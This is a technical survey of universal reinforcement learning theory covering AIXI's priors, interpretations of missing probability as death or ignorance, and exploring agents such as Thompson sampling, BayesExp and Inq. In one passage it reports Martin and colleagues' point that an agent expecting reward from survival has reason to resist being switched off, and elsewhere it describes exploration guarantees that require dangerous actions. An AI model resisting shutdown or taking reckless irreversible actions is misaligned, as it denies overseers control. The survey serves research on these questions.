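A single deviation from the prescribed policy can end the dogmatic prior's effect. The punishing environment assigns probability 1 to one particular observation and a reward of 0 after a deviation, so any other result reduces its weight to zero. From then on, the agent behaves like AIXI with the ordinary mixture ξ.

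This may be hard to bring about from outside. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the theorem, a commenter imagines an AIXI whose prior makes it output nothing but "I am stupid". Its trainers could withhold all reward until it expects less than about ε from carrying on. But if ε is small enough, an occasional stray reward, for instance from a cosmic ray, might keep its expectations high enough for it to continue.

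A very short horizon also frees AIXI from the imposed policy. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict sequences if it maximizes only the next reward. When the imposed policy gives the wrong bit, such an agent comes to expect almost no reward from obeying, so it loses almost nothing by trying the other bit. An agent with a longer horizon still obeys at that step because it expects reward from the policy's later correct bits.

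The construction also requires an inescapable hell to threaten the agent with. Ergodic Markov decision processes contain no such hell, so Hutter's guarantee for them with a growing horizon holds for any choice of prior weights.

### Indifference and false hope

A designer can build indifference into a prior as well as fear. For an agent that cares only about its first m steps, Leike and Hutter construct an indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. In the programming language used to define this prior, every program begins with a string of m bits, and each 1 flips the agent's action at the corresponding step before the environment receives it.

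All strings of length m have equal weight. With m = 3, if the agent chooses the actions 000, the environment receives each of the eight possible sequences with weight 1/8, and the same is true if it chooses 101 or any other sequence. The agent therefore expects the same rewards whatever it does. Each action is flipped or left unchanged independently, so nothing the agent learns at one step helps at the next, and its behaviour depends entirely on how the designer breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural because it contains no program of m bits or fewer. The result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the language stays the same.

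Leike adds a Gödel prior, which targets AIXI*tl*, a computable approximation of AIXI. AIXI*tl* runs a program only if it has a proof that the program does not overstate the value of its own policy. Leike's language adds to every program a search for a contradiction in arithmetic, and makes the program output an impossibly high value if the search succeeds. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and every program works as before. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent can't verify any program and takes no action.

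A prior can also make the agent reckless, as a commenter in *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* points out. If heaven replaces hell in the punishing environment, the agent is 91% sure that some untested action brings the maximum reward forever. It will take that action at once, unless it already expects more than 0.91 without it. One observation corrects the error if the action is harmless, but if the action leads into a trap, the correction comes too late. A false fear, by contrast, can last indefinitely because it keeps the agent from testing it.

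### Optimal by whose prior?

These constructions weaken the claim that AIXI acts optimally. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a measure that uses a different prior. They also prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as the best under some prior.

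The measure can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose a prior gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads to either heaven or hell. Policies then score above 0.999 if they start with the right action and below 0.001 if they start with the wrong one. A critic can therefore give an AIXI with some other prior a score below 0.001 by finding out its first action and choosing a prior of this kind in which that action leads to hell.

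Pareto optimality does not depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is. Suppose a second policy does better than the first in some environment. Then the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the first policy maximum reward forever and the second minimum reward forever, so the second cannot be at least as good in every environment.

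AIXI's decision whether to explore is therefore optimal only relative to its prior, so a designer can't judge whether its caution is reasonable without judging whether the prior is reasonable.

### Three replies

Some commenters in the online discussion object that the dogmatic prior is contrived. One says that an agent should follow its priors, and that the only problem here is that somebody has made hell artificially likely. Another suggests choosing an ordinary programming language, such as C++, without adding anything strange to it. Several suspect that the problem arises only in a language designed to cause it, but they concede that nobody has proved this.

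Leike and Hutter consider ways to make the intuition precise. A designer might accept a language only if short translators connect it with some reference language in both directions. The dogmatic language passes easily in one direction, because ordinary programs need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run on it (4 bits for ε = 0.1 and 10 bits for ε = 0.001). In the other direction, the translator must describe the imposed policy, ε and the reference machine. The test is therefore strictest on complicated policies, since a dogma as simple as "do nothing" adds very little to the translator's length.

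The test also assumes that somebody has already chosen a good reference language. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. So the reply works against the exact priors in the proofs, which nobody would choose by accident, but it gives no rule for recognising a good prior. Even a sensible language doesn't help an agent in an environment that an adversary has designed to punish its first move.

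Another reply is to add exploration, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives as the remedy for bad priors. It names Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Forced experiments do break the dogma, since one deviation is enough. But Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp, an agent with a guarantee of this kind, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

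A commenter doubts that any fixed minimum of exploration could be right. Suppose two theories of physics fit all observations so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the second theory is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how likely the second theory is, which again depends on the prior.

The third reply is to supervise the exploration. People could override the agent's controls during an initial learning phase and force it to produce varied outputs until it has lost its unfounded expectations of harm and reward. A critic answers that some errors would remain after any training people would permit. For example, the agent may put a large weight on an environment exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No trainer can let the agent test that belief, so the agent may still act on it after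 training.

### Probabilities that do not add up to one

The reward scale matters because of an oddity in AIXI's mixture. Some programs produce observations for a while and then compute for ever without producing another. No algorithm can pick out all such programs in advance, since that would require solving the halting problem, so the mixture has to include them. As a result, the probabilities it gives to all possible next observations may add up to, say, 0.97. The missing probability after history h and action a is

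L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ξ(e | h, a)

where the sum covers every possible observation and reward e. Mathematicians call such a defective distribution a semimeasure.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes interpreting the missing 0.03 of probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die at this step. On this interpretation, death means receiving no further observation, after which the agent can't act because a policy responds only to complete histories. AIXI's mixture has this shortfall as a by-product, whereas the probabilities in an ordinary distribution sum to 1.

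"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that death, modeled as the end of the agent's interaction history, is equivalent to entering an inescapable state with a reward of 0. The agent's value is a sum of rewards over the histories that continue, so a history that stops adds nothing further. Death therefore has a value of 0 without anyone having to tell the agent what death is or how bad it is.

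### What happens when the designer shifts the rewards

A designer can normally multiply all rewards by a positive number and add a constant without changing any of the agent's decisions. For AIXI, adding a constant can change them, because it shifts every reward the agent can receive but leaves the value of death at 0.

Martin and colleagues work out the two extreme cases for an agent that already knows its environment, where death has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative, as on a scale from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids any action that means certain and immediate death whenever some available action has a value above 0. On a scale from −1 to 0, death is the best possible outcome. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

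Between the extremes, the shift works like a dial. In the example from the previous section, the safe action pays 0.5 and the untested action brings a lasting reward of 1 with probability g, a permanent loss with probability q, and otherwise a harmless failure. Let the permanent loss be death and add a constant c to every reward. At a discount of 0.99, trying is better than staying with the safe action if

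0.505 × g − 0.005 > q × (0.495 + c)

For rewards from 0 to 1 this gives the same limits as before.

| Range of rewards | Highest acceptable chance of death if g = 5% | Highest acceptable chance of death if g = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 31 | 0.07% | 0.31% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| 0 to 1 | 4.1% | 19.4% |
| −0.25 to 0.75 | 8.3% | 39% |
| −1 to 0 | no limit | no limit |

In the last row, the agent would try the untested action even with no chance of success, provided the chance of death exceeded about 1%.

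High rewards therefore make AIXI cautious without using up the reward scale, as a very negative reward for traps would. But they only make it more cautious about traps that end its observations. A robot that falls off a ledge and lies there with a working camera has not died in this sense. It keeps receiving the lowest reward, which rises with all the others, so the shift doesn't change how the agent treats such a fall. On a scale from 30 to 31, being stuck at the bottom forever is worth 30 and death is worth 0, so the agent will accept almost any lasting incapacity to avoid even a small chance of death.

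A designer who dislikes this dependence can add a death state to the model and choose its reward. Martin and colleagues see a possible use for the dependence. An agent that expects more reward from surviving has a reason to resist being switched off. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, which might stop it before it became dangerous. Nobody would have to define and enforce a forbidden condition.

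They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, because it could harm others unless it has a way to destroy itself without harming them. The theorem also does not fully support the proposal, because it covers an agent that knows which actions are fatal, and AIXI would have to learn this from a history in which it has never died.

### Learning from having survived

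An agent never observes its own death, and Martin and colleagues show how this affects AIXI's beliefs. They compare a risky environment with a safe twin, which rescales the risky environment's predictions to add up to one, so that the agent never dies there. Each time the agent survives a step that carried some risk, the safe twin gains weight relative to the risky environment, and no observation can lower its relative weight.

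Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 10% at every step, and the agent initially considers this environment and an otherwise identical safe one equally likely. If the agent survives 20 steps, its odds in favour of the risky environment are multiplied by 0.9²⁰, which brings them to about 1 to 8. Its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step drops from 5% to 1.1%, while the real risk is still 10%. Only 12% of agents in the risky environment live that long. The agent's Bayesian reasoning is sound, since if half of a large group of agents had started in each environment, about 11% of the survivors would be in the risky one. However, those agents would underestimate their risk and have no warning of it.

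Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, whose prior covers all computable environments, estimates a probability of dying that tends to zero along the path it takes, even where the true probability does not. This limit matters little in an environment that kills nearly every agent early on. But the estimate starts to fall after the first risk AIXI survives, which makes it bolder specifically about the dangers it keeps exposing itself to.

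AIXI may keep its fear of dangers it avoids. In Martin and colleagues' example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, which means certain death. With positive rewards, an agent that believes this never jumps. The risky environment and an otherwise identical one where the jump is safe assign the same probabilities to everything that happens on the path the agent takes, so their relative weights never change and the agent keeps believing that the jump might kill it. The dogmatic prior preserved a groundless fear in the same way, and AIXI cannot tell a justified fear from a groundless one without jumping.

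### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether missing probability is related to death. A program that stops producing output has failed to make a prediction, which is a poor reason to expect the world to end. They know of no strong argument that such failures tend to coincide with death. They offer an alternative interpretation in which the missing 0.03 represents outcomes about which the agent knows nothing.

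Such an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Each distribution spreads the missing probability over the possible futures in a different way, and Wyeth and Hutter value a policy by how well it does under the worst of them. They calculate this value with the Choquet integral, a generalised average for probabilities that need not be additive.

When the lowest possible reward is 0, as on AIXI's standard scale, the worst future after a program stops producing output is a reward of 0 at every step. That future is worth exactly as much as death, so an agent that assumes the worst after the output stops makes the same choices as one that treats the stop as death.

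They differ on other scales. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment where action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 2, but each use of action 2 carries a probability of 1/2 that the environment produces nothing more, not even the reward for that step. Successive rewards count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If silence means death, always taking action 2 is worth

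2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent prefers action 1. Wyeth and Hutter observe that action 2 is worth more on the ignorance reading, because 0 isn't a possible reward here. The worst that can follow the silence is a reward of 1 at every step. Counting that reward from the step at which the silence begins adds

1 × [(1/2 − 1/4) + (1/4 − 1/16) + (1/8 − 1/64) + …] = 2/3

Always taking action 2 is then worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which is more than 1, so the agent chooses action 2, which it would otherwise have avoided because of the risk of death.

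With negative rewards, the change has the opposite effect. An agent that treats silence as death prefers it, because a reward of 0 is better than any reward it could get while alive. An agent that treats silence as ignorance expects the lowest possible reward forever, so it has no reason to seek silence. Adding a constant to all rewards no longer affects its decisions either, because the lowest possible reward shifts by the same amount. For this agent, every row in the table above would show the limits for rewards from 0 to 1.

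The designer can still adjust the agent's caution, but it now depends on the lowest reward that the designer lists as possible, even if no environment ever gives that reward. Listing a reward of −30 would make the agent as wary of silence as a trap worth −30 would.

Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The usual method, due to Ray Solomonoff, ignores programs that produce no further output and relies on the others. In the perilous environment, an agent using this method would assign action 2 a value of 2, as if it carried no risk.

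## Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq: exploring until the environment is learned

AIXI's caution is only as reliable as its prior, and AIXI stops testing that prior once it expects further tests to reduce its reward. Several other agents hold the same kind of beliefs but follow an extra rule that makes them keep testing, even through actions a Bayes-optimal agent would avoid. This extra exploration lets their designers prove that the agents eventually behave almost as well as if they had known their environment.

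### Two standards for eventual success

Lattimore and Hutter defined this guarantee in two forms in 2011. Let V*(t) be the highest value any policy can reach in the true environment after the agent's history up to step t, and V(t) the value of the agent's own policy at the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1 in every environment of the class,

V*(t) − V(t) → 0

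It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap disappears:

(1/n) × [sum of V*(t) − V(t) over the first n steps] → 0

A two-armed bandit shows the difference between weak and strong asymptotic optimality. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the player pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good arm at all other steps. Bad pulls become increasingly rare, with only 20 in the first million steps, so the average gap tends to zero and the player is weakly asymptotically optimal. But each bad pull loses a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, this creates a gap of at least 0.1 that recurs at every bad pull, so the player is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

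Now suppose the player pulls the bad arm at random, with probability 1/t at step t. It still makes bad pulls forever, about 14 in the first million steps. But value is an expectation, calculated before the random choice, so the gap at step t is at most 1/t. The gap therefore tends to zero, and the player meets the strong standard even though it never stops exploring.

Both formulas start from the agent's current situation, so an agent that destroys itself at the first step still meets the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable when an agent learns in environments where some mistakes can't be undone.

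### How far ahead the agent may look

Lattimore and Hutter studied the class of all deterministic computable environments, and they proved three impossibility results for it.

The first is that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard if the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. With a discount of 0.99, taking "down" 29 times in a row lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to about 0.37, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making such runs. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a run of 29 downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never discovers this reward because it no longer makes such runs. Its value stays at 0.5 or less, while always going down would be worth about 0.75.

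The second result is that no computable policy can meet even the weak standard. Anyone who has the agent's program can write an environment that computes which of two actions the agent will take and pays 1 only for the other, so the agent never earns anything. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) notes that a simple change extends the proof to computable policies that choose at random. Lattimore and Hutter argue that such an environment is about as complex as the agent and would be a problem only in an adversarial world. Computable agents can succeed in smaller classes, such as a finite list of environments. The agents described below are therefore idealisations, like AIXI, if their candidates include every computable environment.

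The third result limits how far ahead the agent may look. Suppose the discount function gives step t a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)), so that an agent of age t places half of its remaining weight on the next t steps. Let "up" give a reward of 0.5 and "down" a reward of 0.25, and suppose there may be a reward of 1 that unlocks only if the agent goes down at every step from some step t to step 2t. To test this, the agent has to go down for as many steps as it has already lived. Each test pulls the average value over its life at least 1/64 below the best attainable, so an agent that keeps testing fails the weak standard. An agent that stops testing also fails, because in some environment the reward exists and going down would be worth at least 5/8, while the agent gets only 1/2.

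The table gives effective horizons that leave out 1% of the total weight.

| Weight of step t | Horizon at age 100 | Horizon at age 10,000 | Horizon at age 1,000,000 | Weakly optimal agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | 459 | 459 | 459 | Yes |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 110 | about 940 | about 9,200 | Yes |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 9,900 | 990,000 | 99,000,000 | No |

For the first row, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that keeps a list of candidate environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it begins a burst of about log t random actions. In a million steps, this makes about 14 bursts and roughly 100 exploratory actions. The bursts lengthen without limit, so they eventually cover the whole effective horizon. If a better plan exists that would show the agent's current candidate is wrong, one of the bursts will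 eventually follow that plan by chance. For the second row, where the horizon grows but more slowly than the agent ages, the weakly optimal agent is BayesExp, described below.

### Why a timetable of random actions falls short

Many practical learners occasionally take random actions, with a probability that follows a preset schedule. In the simplest schedule, called ε-greedy, this probability is the same small number ε at every step. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that this is enough in Markov decision processes, where the agent keeps returning to the same states, but it isn't enough in general environments.

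Suppose a safe action pays 0.5, and pressing a button pays 0. If the agent presses the button at step 2, 4, 8, 16 or any later power of two, the safe action pays 1 from then on. At any other step the button does nothing. The agent's beliefs rate the button as useless, so it presses only when its timetable makes it, which happens with probability 1/t at step t. Over its entire life, the expected number of presses at the right moment is

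1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

and the probability that it never presses at the right moment is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. A timetable that declines more slowly would find this button but miss another one, because an environment can space its decisive steps as far apart as it likes. A constant ε would find every such button, but the agent would then go on wasting the same share of its time on random presses for ever.

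With a discount of 0.9, the agent that misses the button fails the strong standard, since at every power of two it could have raised its value from 0.5 to 0.9. It still meets the weak standard, because a decisive step affects its value only when it is at most a few dozen steps away, and the agent is that close to one less and less often. So an agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal while collecting half the reward it could have had.

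Isolated random actions also fail if the agent needs a sequence of actions. If it has to press the button on two successive steps, the expected number of pairs of successive presses after the first step is only 1/2 over the agent's whole life. Lattimore and Hutter's agent therefore explores in bursts of increasing length.

An agent can instead explore according to what it still has to learn, regardless of its age. If it has never pressed the button at a power of two, it can learn something by doing so at step 1,024. Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe exploration guided by information as one of the few known methods that work in general environments.

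### Thompson sampling: acting on one hypothesis at a time

William Thompson proposed this method for bandits in 1933. Leike and colleagues extended it to general environments as a loop of three steps.

1. Draw one environment at random, giving each candidate a probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights on everything that happened, and return to step 1.

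Thompson sampling avoids the mistake of the agent in the section on AIXI, which gave up on action 1 too early. After the action failed at step 100, that agent assigned a probability of 1/103 to it ever giving a reward, and never tried it again. In the long run, about one in every 103 draws by a Thompson sampler with the same beliefs is an environment in which action 1 already gives a reward. After such a draw, the sampler tries the action. With a discount of 0.9 and a fresh draw every 44 steps, this takes roughly 5,000 steps on average. If action 1 started to give rewards at step 200, the sampler will find out.

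Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between V* and V tends to zero in every environment of the class. The true environment μ never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and following its optimal plan. Any false environment ρ that also keeps its weight gets the same treatment. Sooner or later the agent has tested ρ's predictions both on the plan that is best for μ and on the plan that is best for ρ. If ρ is still plausible after that, it must agree closely with μ about both plans. Therefore

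value of μ's plan in μ ≈ value of μ's plan in ρ ≤ value of ρ's plan in ρ ≈ value of ρ's plan in μ

The inequality holds because ρ's plan is by definition the best one in ρ. So even when the agent draws the wrong environment, it follows a plan that is almost as good as the best plan for the true environment.

This guarantee, called asymptotic optimality in mean, allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less likely. Neither it nor the weak standard implies the other. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter, and others, later say that it does.

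Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In the counterexample, a reward may have become available at the end of a two-step path, so the agent has to check for it repeatedly. After the first step, the agent would do better to turn back, but it has committed to the environment it sampled and continues. With a discount of 0.9, its value at that point is at least 0.045 below optimal, and this happens infinitely often.

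Thompson sampling can also do much worse than Bayes-optimal behaviour. Suppose a bandit has one arm that gives a reward of 0.99 and 100 others, of which one gives 1 and the rest give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal player always pulls the 0.99 arm, and its regret after 100 steps is 1. Every environment the Thompson sampler can draw has its best arm among the 100, so the sampler tries about 50 of them before it finds the right one. Leike and colleagues put its regret at half the number of arms, here 50.

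### When Thompson sampling has low regret

Asymptotic optimality is a guarantee about the agent's present position, so it limits regret only if the effects of past mistakes fade. Leike and colleagues therefore require the environment to be recoverable, meaning that even the worst past behaviour eventually makes almost no difference to the best attainable value. If the environment is recoverable and the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The theorem also sets three conditions on the discount function: every step must have some weight, later steps must not have more weight than earlier ones, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. If some steps had no weight, the agent could lose reward at steps that don't count towards its value.

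The environment with the button is not recoverable. Long before the next power of two, an agent that pressed the button at the right moment has a value of 1, while one that didn't can attain little more than 0.5, however old the agents are. Without recoverability, regret can grow in proportion to time even for the policy that maximises discounted reward in the true environment, because that policy may take an immediate gain that leads to a permanent loss in the distant future.

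Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the discount function but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. The discount function in the middle row of the table suits the theorem better, because its horizon keeps growing but is still below 1% of the agent's age at one million steps.

### BayesExp: exploring while there is enough to learn

A Thompson sampler only carries out plans that would be best in some environment it considers possible. BayesExp, presented in Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, also carries out plans whose only purpose is to gain information. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the procedure as follows:

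1. Find the policy with the highest expected information gain over the next effective horizon.
2. If this gain exceeds a threshold, follow that policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take the Bayes-optimal action.

The threshold falls towards zero over time. BayesExp exploits only when no plan is expected to yield more information than the threshold, so its predictions must already be nearly right for every plan, including those it would never choose for their reward.

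The agent would never get round to exploiting if there were always plenty left to learn. What prevents this is a prior with finite entropy. Suppose the candidates have starting weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end. The entropy of these weights is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2 bits

although there are infinitely many candidates. Each experiment's expected information gain is the expected drop in this entropy, and entropy cannot fall below zero. All the experiments the agent ever makes can therefore yield no more than 2 bits in total, by its own expectation.

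If the agent starts a burst only when it expects to gain at least 0.01 bits, it can expect to make at most 2/0.01 = 200 bursts in its lifetime. In an environment with prior weight w, the expected number can be up to 1/w times as large, because the agent's mixture gives that environment's histories at least w times their true probability. For a weight of 1/8, the limit is therefore 1,600 expected bursts. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 bits permits ten times as many. If the threshold falls slowly enough, these extra bursts take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, and BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

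During a burst, the agent gives up reward for a full horizon. If it keeps making bursts, the gap between V* and V is large at the start of each one, so the agent fails the strong standard for the same reason as the bandit player who pulls the bad arm at powers of two.

### Inq: exploring with a falling probability

Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, to avoid these collapses in value. It uses the same measure of information as BayesExp but decides randomly at each step whether to explore.

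1. For every length m, Inq works out the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. Such a plan is called an expedition. Inq also keeps track of the m-step expeditions it could have started during the last m − 1 steps.
2. It takes the next action of each of these expeditions with probability

 smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × G

 where G is the expedition's expected information gain and η is a constant that the designer sets.
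3. With the remaining probability, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first expression keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits the single one-step expedition to a probability of at most 1/2, each of the two current two-step expeditions to at most 1/12, and each of the three three-step expeditions to at most 1/36. Over all lengths, these limits add up to exactly 1. The second expression makes exploration depend on how much the agent expects to learn, so an expedition expected to yield no information has probability zero.

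Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition three times in a row, which has a probability of at most (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000. Its designers admit that this looks inefficient, but if Inq committed to long expeditions, its value would plummet repeatedly.

The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal requires a prior with finite entropy. AIXI's usual weights, 2^−K, have infinite entropy, so Inq multiplies the exponent by a number just above 1, which slightly reduces the weights of complex environments. Because Inq can then gain only finitely many bits of information, its probability of exploring tends to zero. If its predictions for some m-step plan stayed wrong, the best m-step expedition would keep offering information, Inq would complete such expeditions infinitely often, and it would gain more bits than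 its prior allows. Its predictions for every plan of any fixed length must therefore become correct. Once they are, the Bayes-optimal action is nearly the best one, and Inq almost always takes it.

Inq also finds the button that works only at time steps that are powers of two. Until Inq presses it at such a step, the hypothesis that the button works there keeps its weight, and the information Inq would gain by pressing at the next power of two doesn't shrink over time. The probability that Inq presses at those steps therefore stays above some fixed level until it has done so.

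Inq was the first agent with a proof of strong optimality for all computable environments, including those with random events. This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's first result, which applies only to policies without randomness. The proof assumes a bounded horizon, which excludes the second and third discount functions in the table. If the horizon keeps growing, it may grow faster than the agent can learn about the more distant future. Inq's designers suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal over this class, but in 2019 they left the question open.

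### Agents that want only to know

Inq's expeditions are based on a knowledge-seeking agent that Laurent Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2013. This agent ignores reward and maximises expected information gain. Leike points out that it faces no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because it only explores. Orseau's earlier versions, from 2011, sought observations to which the mixture gave a low probability. In a deterministic environment this is nearly the same goal, since an observation can be uncertain there only if the agent doesn't yet know which environment it is in.

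According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal over all deterministic computable environments. Here "optimal" must refer to the information they collect, because Lattimore and Hutter's theorem rules out the same result for reward.

An information-seeking agent has a reason to avoid places where nothing more can be learned. Suppose ten experiments are available, each yielding one bit, and one of them would leave the agent stuck somewhere with nothing further to discover. If the agent begins with that experiment, it gains 1 bit in all. If it leaves it until last, it gains 10. An agent that expects to live long enough and counts every bit equally will therefore do that experiment last, but it will still do it, because by then it has nothing else to learn. Since reward doesn't affect its choices,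 this agent would seek out a hell with a reward of 0 for ever if it offered endless discoveries, and would have no reason to stay in a heaven that it fully understood.

### Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent explores without random choices or a measure of information. It picks the plausible environment in which it could achieve the highest value and acts as if that environment were the true one until the evidence contradicts it. If the agent gets the value it expected, it has done as well as it could, and if not, it has learned something. With a finite list of N deterministic environments, every disappointment eliminates at least one candidate, so there can be at most N − 1. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove that such agents achieve asymptotic optimality for any finite or compact class of environments, and they give finite error bounds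 for the finite deterministic case. They also note that a Bayesian agent can fail on a finite deterministic class even if every candidate has a positive weight. An optimistic agent will try an action that is unlikely to succeed under its prior if even one surviving candidate predicts a large reward.

### Experiments in gridworlds

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared several of these agents using the JavaScript implementation described in *AIXIjs* (2017). Their standard environment was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile was a hidden dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stood on it. The agent received a penalty of 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It could see only which of the four adjacent tiles were walls. It could always walk back the way it had come, so it could recover from any mistake.

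The discount was 0.99, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The agents could not compute the best plan exactly, so they looked 6 steps ahead and estimated the value of their plans from 600 simulated futures. The theorems assume that an agent plans over its effective horizon, which is 459 steps at this discount.

Each agent started with one of two sets of beliefs. In the first, the agent knew the maze and had to find out which of the 100 tiles was the dispenser. In the second, it was uncertain about every tile separately, including the walls and the number of dispensers. The Bayes-optimal agent performed significantly better with the second set, because having more to learn made it explore more. With either set, it effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one larger 20 × 20 maze, it settled for an inferior dispenser and never found the better one.

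The knowledge-seeking agents differed in how they reacted to the dispenser. Under the first set of beliefs, finding it gives an agent all the information available, about 6.6 bits. After that, the agents that seek improbable observations stayed at the dispenser, because its random payouts were the only unpredictable events left. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. Under the second set of beliefs, the information-seeking agent walked past the dispenser in the run the paper illustrates, and had seen more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

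Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, with low average reward and large differences between runs. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. For any environment it draws, the sampler plans to go to one particular tile and wait there, which is a slow way to search a maze. And if the drawn environment places the dispenser more than 6 steps away, the dispenser is beyond the planning horizon and the agent does nothing useful. From a corner of an open 10 × 10 grid, 72 of the 100 tiles are more than 6 steps away. The gap narrowed when the agents planned 10 steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per action instead of a fixed number of simulations, because planning for a single environment takes less computation than planning for the whole mixture.

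The 2017 experiments did not include BayesExp, but Cohen and colleagues added it in 2019 when they tested Inq with the same software, discount, number of runs and planning settings, and with η set to 1. On the 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed similarly. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp again performed similarly, and Inq did better than Thompson sampling. The short planning horizon probably explains much of this, since 93% of the tiles on an open grid of that size are more than 6 steps from the starting corner. A Thompson sampler that draws one of those tiles acts at random, whereas Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to head for the nearest tile they haven't visited.

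## Why an agent guaranteed to learn is destroyed or incapacitated

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq never entirely stop exploring. This did little harm in the mazes described above, where an agent could always go back. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove that in a world with permanent dangers, such exploration eventually leaves the agent destroyed or incapacitated. Their proof relies on the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, not on how an agent achieves it, so it covers any agent with that guarantee, including those not yet designed.

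Leike remarked in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure, so an agent either ends up in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. *AIXIjs* repeats the point and calls the necessary exploration "gung-ho". Cohen and Hutter later supplied exact conditions and a proof. A revised version from 2021, with Elliot Catt as a co-author, adds experiments.

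### Events and opportunities

The theorem applies to events in general, including the agent's destruction. An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the robot falls off the ledge at some point, or all those in which the alarm never sounds. A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with the robot standing at the ledge. The difference matters because no finite history can establish that the alarm will never sound.

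An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a context that keeps recurring for ever and that a computer program can recognise,
- a computable deterministic policy to follow from that context,
- a fixed number of steps to follow it for, and
- a fixed probability ε above zero,

such that each time the agent follows the policy from that context for that many steps, the event happens with probability at least ε, independently of earlier attempts. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible".

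Suppose a warehouse robot's rounds keep bringing it back to a ledge, where driving along the edge for five steps carries a 1% risk of a fatal fall. As long as the robot survives, it keeps getting this opportunity, with ε = 0.01. If somebody puts up a railing and the warehouse has no other dangers, destruction becomes inaccessible.

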